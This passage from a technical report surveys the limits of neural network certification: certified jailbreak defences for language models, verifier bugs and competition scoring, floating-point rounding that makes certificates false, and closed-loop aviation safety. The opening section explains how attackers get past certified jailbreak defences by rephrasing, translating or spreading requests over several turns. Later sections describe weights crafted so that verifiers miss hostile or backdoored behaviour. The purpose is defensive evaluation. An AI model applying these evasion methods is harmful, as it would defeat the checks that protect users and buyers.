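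The certificate covers only the harmful prompts that the filter recognizes. If the filter recognizes 92 of 100, an attacker can use one of the other eight unchanged. An attacker can also rephrase the request or translate it into another language. Erasing tokens then doesn't recover the original prompt, so the certificate doesn't apply.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues remove random parts of the user's text, leave the fixed instructions intact, and combine the model's decisions on many such fragments, so smoothing does not need to recover the original prompt exactly. Their certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain number of tokens, and the calculation resembles the one for deleted words. By that calculation, a near-unanimous vote can withstand 20 changed tokens only if each fragment keeps less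 than 3.5% of the text, or about seven tokens out of 200. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to work out the meaning from fragments.

On the language model Llama-3, the defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and usefulness on harmless prompts was 94.1%. The 1.2% covers only the attacks the researchers tried, so a buyer would still need to know what share of prompts have a certificate.

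SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it was the first defence with a formal certificate against such attacks, but the proof assumes that the attacks are "k-unstable", meaning that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

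The certificate depends heavily on the assumption that changing k characters is enough to stop the attack. Suppose the attacker's text has 100 characters, and the defence changes each with a probability of 10%. If five changes stop the attack, it fails on about 98% of the copies, and the vote is almost certain to go the right way. If stopping it takes 20 changes, it fails on only about 0.2% of the copies, and the certificate offers almost no protection. Engineers can estimate k for known attacks, but they can't measure it for future ones. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack may still succeed with a small probability after k changes. The resulting bounds use data from real attacks, so they too depend on future attacks behaving like those in the data.

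These proofs also cover only a single prompt. An attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites work in which psychological manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

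## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

Suppose a certificate covers exactly the changes that an attacker can make. The proof usually still concerns an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, whereas the product runs a program that rounds. The proof also comes from another program, the verifier, which may itself be wrong. A false certificate is one that a verifier issues although the running network violates the property. It can arise in three ways:

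- A bug makes the verifier deviate from the method that its designers proved sound.
- The verifier rounds its own calculations and ends up with a bound that is slightly too good.
- The proof is right about the ideal network, but the running network rounds and returns a different label.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can change a result completely. Neural networks usually use single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can store only even numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, so the result depends on the order of operations as well as the format.

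### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2023 verifier competition, the tool Marabou reported proving every property in a set of problems about vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No other tool found a counterexample to any of these properties. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou relied on. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate why it matters that most test problems have no known right answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether a verifier that claims a proof is better than its rivals or wrong.

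They therefore trained networks to make a mistake at a chosen point. For each test input, they picked a random altered version close to the edge of an ℓ∞ ball around the input. They trained the network to mislabel that version and to resist attacks everywhere else in the ball. Training stopped increasing the wrong label's lead once it reached 0.01, because a larger lead would have made the mistake easier to find. On two networks, with balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labeled input.

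Verifiers often run quick attacks before they start a proof, so a counterexample that those attacks can find would not test the proof itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the counterexamples missed by much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these 206 problems is wrong.

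| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers and a network with tanh activations |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
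| PyRAT | 0 | |

(PyRAT and the newer Marabou could not process the vision transformers, which contain 20 of the 206 counterexamples.)

Average pooling slides a small window across an image and replaces the contents of each window with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculated their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. When a network used a different step, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. auto_LiRPA's developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

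α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took first and second place in the 2025 competition, so a supplier might well have cited their agreement as confirmation. On these networks it confirmed nothing, because both tools had the same mistake in the same library. A buyer who wants a second opinion should choose a verifier that doesn't share its bounding code with the first one.

None of the tools made an error on the 16 plainer ReLU networks in the collection, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This suggests that bugs are more likely in the code for less common kinds of layer. Bugs can also occur in how a verifier handles the property to be proved. With ten classes, a counterexample is an input for which any one of the nine wrong labels scores highest, so a proof has to rule out all nine. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a bug in how an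 open-source verifier handled such "or" conditions. The bug appeared only under a particular combination of circumstances, and the developers accepted a fix.

### What the verifier competition can detect

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, discourages guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Reporting a doubtful proof therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the proof is more than 93.75% likely to be correct (150 ÷ 160). But the organizers usually don't know the right answers, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if a rival supplies a valid counterexample. If every tool makes the same mistake, or no tool finds a counterexample, the false proofs still earn points.

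Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong results of 2025 under two rules, and Ladner and colleagues published the count for 2026. These are the tools with at least one wrong result:

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
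| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, blames its poor result partly on a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples the tool wrote out. SobolBox searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling, so its "proved" answers are unsound, as its developer acknowledges. α,β-CROWN had one wrong result in 2026 and solved 3,164 problems.

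The two columns for 2025 differ because Kaulen and colleagues counted the results once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of one millionth in the network's output. They did both because the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so an input could violate the property on a contestant's machine but satisfy it on the organizers'. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted more proofs. With it, 18 of CORA's proofs changed from accepted to wrong, which lowered its accepted proofs from 926 to 908 and raised its wrong results from 2 to 20.

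Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance can change the problem, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds an input that violates only the relaxed version. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the original property with no tolerance when the organizers run the network in one fixed software environment. If it only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organizers' run also involves rounding, so borderline cases can still depend on the machine.

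Problems with known answers can expose errors that all the tools share. One set in the competition translates logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, into ReLU networks. The 2026 competition also included 60 problems from SoundnessBench. However, the organizers still describe using known answers to determine scores as an idea for the future.

Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, almost as many as the winner, and had no wrong results. That is good evidence for the tool, but a false proof would have been counted as wrong only if a rival tool had found a counterexample.

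### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong if it ignores rounding errors in its calculations. Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 with networks that contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger. Numerical errors in the verifier's optimization solver kept it from detecting the backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tried the same attack on several published verifiers, old and new. It worked on three that use optimization solvers, but on none that rely on bound propagation.

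In 2022, Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in certified radii. Rounding made some radii slightly larger than the exact calculation allows, and they found adversarial examples in the gap.

This problem has well-known solutions. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding errors only make the bounds more cautious. PyRAT does this, although its developers now promise soundness against rounding only on CPUs, not on GPUs. A verifier can also calculate with exact fractions, as the certifier by Tobler et al. does. Many tools do neither. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, nnenum and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

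### Rounding inside the running network

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still certify robustness that the running network lacks if the network itself rounds. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this in 2020 with complete verifiers, which can prove robustness right up to the true limit. They searched for images almost exactly ε from the nearest change of label. If that change is slightly more than ε away for the ideal network, rounding can bring it within ε for the running one.

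Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation has a similar gap even when the verifier rounds outward. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in single precision. From left to right, every intermediate result is exact and the sum is 2, so interval arithmetic in that order gives a range that contains only 2. If the computer instead starts with 2²⁴, then adds each 1 before −2²⁴, rounding removes both 1s and the sum is 0, which is outside the proved range.

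The order in which a computer adds numbers often varies with the processor, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once. In some systems it changes randomly from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

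To show that an attacker could exploit this, they altered a network for handwritten digits so that its behavior depends on the environment it runs in. It classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in its normal state and 0.11% in its hostile state. One version is in the normal state in double precision and the hostile state in single precision. Another switches state depending on the order in which numbers are added. When this version ran on a graphics processor with the library PyTorch, its accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

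Szász and colleagues then ran eight published verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the hostile behaviour when it depended on precision. When it depended on the order of operations, all ten detected the easiest version, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest. The hardest version never turned hostile in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it would have done no harm there. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because it is rarely possible to know every order in which a network's operations might run.

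These verifiers may have proved true statements about the ideal network, so Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. A supplier making a safety claim needs practical soundness.

### How often rounding makes a certificate false

Murray asked whether the same thing can happen to certificates from the Lipschitz check. The answer was not obvious, because a Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the scores can change, and the overestimate might be enough to offset the rounding errors. Murray tested the certifier by Tobler et al., which calculates exactly and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network.

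The first search, for counterexamples of any size, found 30 for each of three networks. All were at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas the smallest change to a pixel that an 8-bit image can store is about 0.004. They show that the certifier's caution doesn't guarantee soundness, but they are too small to matter in practice.

The second search used ordinary test images and the radii at which Tobler et al. had evaluated the networks (0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, all in the ℓ2 norm). For each certified image, an attack searched the ball for another 8-bit image that the running network labels differently, and found none. This is good evidence, though not proof, that rounding rarely matters for networks with ordinary training in single precision.

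In the last experiment, Murray took the role of an adversary who controls the weights. The altered networks add a very large constant to the outputs of the last hidden layer and cancel its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the constant is cancelled.

Suppose the four-pixel classifier's program adds 2²⁴ to the score difference and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic, the certificate for the image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) still holds for any ε below 0.3. In single precision, the clean image's difference of 1.5 becomes 2, so the label is still A. But at ε = 0.2 an attacker can reduce the exact difference to 0.5, which the program computes as 0, so the certificate is false if the program answers B in a tie.

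The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found an 8-bit image within the certified ball that the running network labels differently, so at least 24 certificates were false. On the other two datasets, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The certifier could not detect the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change the Lipschitz constant and the exact margins stayed nearly the same.

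### A certificate that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant of the ideal network and makes two further deductions from the margin. The new check issues a certificate only if, for every other class,

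margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here the margin is the one the running program computes for the image x, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. The exact margin at x may be lower than the computed one by up to E₁. Moving to another image in the ball can lower the exact margin by up to L × ε. The program's margin for that image may be lower than the exact one by up to E₂, a bound that has to hold for every image in the ball.

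For the four-pixel classifier with the added constant, the computed margin is 2, and each of the two rounding errors can be as large as 1. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can lower the exact margin by 1.0. Subtracting all three gives 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the classifier fails the check and gets no certificate. Without the constant, the margin is 1.5 and the rounding errors are below a millionth, so about 0.5 remains after subtracting the attacker's 1.0, and the classifier passes.

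Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer. The error leaving a layer is at most the error that entered it, multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify it, plus the rounding error the layer itself adds. That added error grows with the size of the numbers and with how many of them each neuron sums. The calculation also has to rule out overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the format.

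These worst cases can be far more pessimistic than what actually happens. Before a network goes into use, engineers can therefore also run it in double precision and measure how far the single-precision results differ. The measurements replace some of the worst-case estimates without making the check unsound. The table shows certified accuracy for five of Murray's six networks:

| Task | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
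|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Particle physics data | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The check reduces certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the basic version loses more than half of it. Rounding errors matter more there because they grow with the norm of the input, while the deduction for an attack grows with the certified radius ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input has a norm about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the network for handwritten characters has the same hidden layers and loses less than a percentage point.

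The check rejected every certificate Murray had refuted, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-time calculation that takes seconds to minutes. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray found for networks of this size, also accounts for rounding. In single-precision mode, it reached 90% certified accuracy on the digits but no more than 0.02% on the other four image networks.

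The effect of rounding depends greatly on the number format. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account, so a supplier who can accept slower arithmetic can avoid the problem. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, neither tool certified anything. On CIFAR-10, each neuron in the first layer adds up 3,072 products, and in half precision the worst-case error can be larger than the sum of their absolute values. This is a serious limit because many neural network chips use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and energy.

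The guarantee also depends on how the network runs. Murray's bound on rounding holds for any order of addition, so it covers the kind of variation that Szász and colleagues exploited. The machine-checked proof, however, assumes a fixed order. The bound doesn't cover the special routines that many graphics processors use. For the experiments, Murray ran the networks in a simple program on one processor core and avoided the library TensorFlow, which replaces extremely small numbers with zero.

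### Checking the checker

Tobler et al. used machine-checked proofs to verify the certifier program itself, which protects against bugs and rounding errors. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its one-time calculation took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray verified the mathematics with Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, but the certifier that produced the results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

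Murray wrote both the proofs and the Python code with help from AI tools. This matters little for the proofs as long as the definitions, assumptions and theorems are stated correctly, because Rocq checks every step. Rocq does not check the Python code, but Murray checked that its basic calculation reproduces the verified certifier's results on three networks and reviewed the new parts by hand.

Another approach is to have the verifier record its proof so that a smaller, simpler program can check it. For branch and bound, the record could list the cases and why the margin is positive in each. However the verifier chose the cases, the checker only has to confirm that they cover every input and that each bound is right. A bug in the search could then waste time but not produce a false certificate. Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind each work with only one verifier. Ladner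 and colleagues call mandatory proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which now requires evidence for counterexamples but not for proofs. If the proof assumed exact arithmetic, even a perfect record would apply only to the ideal network.

Engineers can avoid that assumption by verifying the network's code directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general tools for verifying C programs. Checking the code matters because small errors in it can do serious damage. In ordinary software, an error in converting between number types once destroyed a $370 million rocket.

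One of their examples is SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives roughly 0.93749994. A proof that relies on the output never falling would not hold for the program.

Manino and colleagues collected 912 such problems with known answers, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong answer for 3%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped. They improved after an earlier version of the collection appeared in 2023, but they are still far from able to certify a useful image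 classifier.

A network can also run in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of digits after the point for every value. Additions are then exact unless a number becomes too large, so their order doesn't matter, and each multiplication has a known maximum error. Szász and colleagues mention this as a promising way to achieve soundness in practice. But the conversion changes the weights, so engineers have to certify the converted network.

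### When the gap matters

For an honest supplier, rounding in the running network is a minor risk. Murray's search found no false certificates at the standard radii when nobody had tampered with the weights, and the errors it did find were far smaller than one step in pixel value in an image file. Changes in camera or lighting that the proof doesn't cover are a much larger source of doubt. The supplier still has to certify the version that ships. If engineers convert the network to 8-bit numbers after certification to fit it on a cheaper chip, the certificate doesn't cover the converted network.

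Verifier bugs can affect honest suppliers just as much. In the networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN in its neuron-splitting mode reported a proof for half of the problems with planted counterexamples, and a supplier would have had no reason to suspect an error. Running a second, independently written verifier is a reasonable precaution, especially for a network with unusual layers. So is testing the verifier on problems of the same type whose answers are known.

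If the weights come from a source the buyer doesn't trust, such as an unknown developer on a public website, an attacker may have chosen them so that the proof doesn't hold for the program that runs. An accuracy test may not reveal this. The altered digit network in Murray's experiment lost only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The networks by Szász and colleagues would fail an accuracy test in the environment that triggers them, but an attacker can use the same method to choose a behaviour that affects only a few inputs.

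A buyer in this position should ask for a certificate that allows for rounding in the number format the product uses, and should run the certifier independently. Comparing the network's scores in single and double precision is a quick first test, because Murray's alteration increased the difference between the scores computed when the network runs and the exact scores about a millionfold. The comparison wouldn't expose every trick. Both checks require the weights, so a buyer who can only use the network through an online service has to rely on someone else to do them.

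## From a property of the network to the safety of a system

A collision between two vehicles depends on distances, speeds and reaction times as well as on a network's output. A certificate can therefore cover the right inputs and the right program without showing that the system is safe. Researchers have studied this gap closely in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu is a favourable case for proofs because its networks are tiny and every input is a quantity that engineers can name.

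### Properties written by engineers

The original ACAS Xu design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Its developers worried that this was too much for certified aircraft computers, so they explored compressing the table into 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

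Katz and colleagues checked ten properties that describe whole ranges of situations, with no norm ball around a recorded encounter. The third property says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

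Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction to the intruder in radians, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, so ψ = π means head-on. The speeds are in feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they tested it on, in just under eight hours of computing.

Proving this property rules out an absurd answer but doesn't show that the system gave good advice early enough. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by about 22 feet. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so if both aircraft are at the same height, they will have one whatever the network advises.

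The formula also covers only half of the nearly head-on headings, which is not apparent from the description in words. Angles run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes an intruder with a heading of 3.12, slightly off to one side, but excludes its mirror image at −3.12.

Some of the other properties turned out to be false. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so the specification was wrong. Another counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. The verifier reports both cases in the same way, so an engineer has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

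These properties are still a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 such problems. Some of these had originally taken days.

### The same networks in flight

Katz and colleagues did not show that following the advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work. Showing it requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the network together with the motion it causes, because each advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the inputs for the next one.

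Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made this analysis easier for the system than real flight would be. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, so that the networks had only finitely many possible inputs. Then they worked backwards from the collisions:

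1. They divided all near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the last advisory, and whether the vertical gap was closing.
2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the grid points there and kept only the situations in which the system would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
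4. They repeated this, second by second. If no situations remained, the collision could not happen. If they reached a situation in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near mid-air collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and the failures persisted when Bak and Tran replayed encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was too slow to avoid a fast intruder, even though it started turning as soon as the intruder came within range. Another is more worrying because the system turned the aircraft back when it was already moving away from the intruder's path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the direction to the intruder passed from −π to π. These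 two values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random testing can easily miss such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number an earlier evaluation used. Batches averaged 17 failures when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when the vertical gap was closing, so more than nine in ten of those batches contained none.

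Sensor noise and slow pilots are unlikely to make the system safer, so favourable assumptions make a discovered failure more convincing and a proof of safety less convincing. Bak and Tran obtained one such proof, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision.

| Result | What it covers | What it assumes |
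|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues: no "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead | One answer at a time from 42 networks | Inputs in the stated ranges, and no harmful rounding errors in the solver |
| Bak and Tran: near mid-air collisions occur | Whole encounters with the original networks | Perfect sensors, instant turns, an intruder that flies straight |
| Bak and Tran: none occur at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second | Whole encounters with rounded inputs, checked once a second | The same, and a product that rounds its inputs in the same way |

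### Following the motion forwards

Most closed-loop tools start with a set of situations that could begin an encounter and bound the commands the network could give in any of them. They then bound where those commands could take the vehicle by the time of the next command. If the resulting set doesn't touch the unsafe region, it becomes the starting set for the next round.

The errors accumulate. Suppose a network steers a robot towards a line, halving its distance from the line every second. If the robot starts within 1 metre of the line, it will be within 1 millimetre after ten seconds. A verifier that uses plain intervals starts with a position between −1 and 1 metres and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5. If it doesn't track how the correction depends on the position, it computes a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten rounds the interval extends about 58 metres on either side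 of the line, and the proof fails even though the robot approaches the line as intended.

Better tools solve this example by keeping a formula that links the correction to the position. But for curved functions the formula is only approximate, and each round's error becomes part of the next round's starting set. Splitting the starting set into small pieces reduces the error but takes more computation.

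Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four such tools on 12 problems. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. These four problems show the range of results:

| Task | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows down | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Bring a drone to a set height and keep it there | 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
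| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 10 seconds | Only CORA proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Keep a spacecraft within its speed limit as it approaches another | 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

For the drone, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. For the pole, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to cover 500 rounds. CORA completed them only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful.

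Small details of how a system is modelled can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time if the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails. A supplier therefore has to verify the controller with the product's timing.

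Safety also depends on how the pilot responds. One of the problems uses VerticalCAS, a related system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The tools tested four initial rates of descent. Two of the four are safe if the pilot always responds with a medium acceleration, but only one is safe if the pilot chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

A violation in this problem is not yet a near mid-air collision. Any vertical separation of 100 feet or less counts as a violation, although at that stage the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

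### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers only five seconds of driving is not much use for a car that drives for hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Their method starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation. A rule for a car might permit acceleration only if the car could still stop in time by braking fully one second later. If the car can stop in time now and the controller follows the rule, the car can still stop in time a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that.

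Mathematicians can prove such a rule safe without considering any network. A verifier then only has to show that the network chooses a permitted action in every situation where the rule applies. Like the properties that Katz and colleagues checked, this one concerns a single answer from the network, but engineers derive it from the physics of the whole system. If it holds and the equations of motion are right, the system stays safe indefinitely.

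Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs. For intruders in level flight, two of the networks were safe and six were not. In one counterexample, the system issued an instruction to climb and then one to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The tool keeps searching after it finds a counterexample, and for one network it listed 49,428 unsafe regions, which engineers could use for retraining or for designing a backup controller. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the two networks that were safe for level flight also had counterexamples.

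### Why cameras are harder

All these proofs rely on inputs with a known physical meaning. "The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a condition on one number. A camera picture of 360 by 200 colour pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and there is no formula for which combinations of them show a runway or a pedestrian. Without one, nobody can write the property "the network detects every pedestrian" in a form that a verifier could prove. A norm ball avoids this problem only for pictures close to one that a person has already labelled.

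A safety requirement for the whole system is often easy to write. For example, an aircraft on a taxiway should stay within 8 metres of the centre line, which can be stated without mentioning pixels. It is harder to connect the aircraft's true position with the network's answer, because that connection depends on the camera, the light and the weather.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured this connection instead of trying to prove it. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example,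 TaxiNet gave the correct heading in 67.5% of the pictures and reported a turn to one side in 30.4%.

They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these error rates and added a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A program can calculate the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state, which here means that the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned more than 35 degrees from it.

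In this model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead gets a wrong steering command 39% of the time at the first step. Within two steps, it has about a 1% chance of turning too far. The model is very coarse, since it has only three headings and counts two turns in the same direction as too far. But the method gives engineers a probability of the event they want to prevent, which a certified accuracy doesn't.

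### What the error rates assume

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures are a representative sample and that conditions stay the same over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark pictures. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network got 964 of the bright pictures right and mistook 44 for a particular turn. With dark pictures, it got 499 right and mistook 621 for the same turn. A probability calculated from pictures taken at noon could therefore be badly wrong at dusk.

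Rare errors are another weak point. TaxiNet never confused the two kinds of turn in 2,101 pictures, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but left out errors that had not occurred in their data. Those calculations were so slow that they covered only a few steps.

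The analysis assumes that errors occur by chance at known rates, so it doesn't cover attacks. Someone who paints a pattern on the taxiway can cause the same error in every picture.

Robustness certificates could still contribute to such a system. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects doubtful pictures and takes new ones. They suggest that a robustness certificate could serve as this check, but for technical reasons they used simpler rules based on the network's internal values. These rules accepted 82.1% of the pictures, raised accuracy on headings from 70% to 76% for the accepted ones, and made the system safer in the model.

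Mangal and colleagues base part of their case for certificates on evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust, and that better accuracy leads to stronger guarantees for the system. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a correlation, so engineers have to test whether that correlation holds for their own network and images.

They also have to check what happens when the system rejects a picture. The taxiway system gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, about three in every 100 million sets of ten pictures would be rejected entirely. But ten pictures taken within a moment show nearly the same scene, so in fog the check might reject them all.

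### Approval in aviation

In aviation, "certified" usually means that an authority has approved a product. A robustness certificate could at most be part of the evidence for such an approval.

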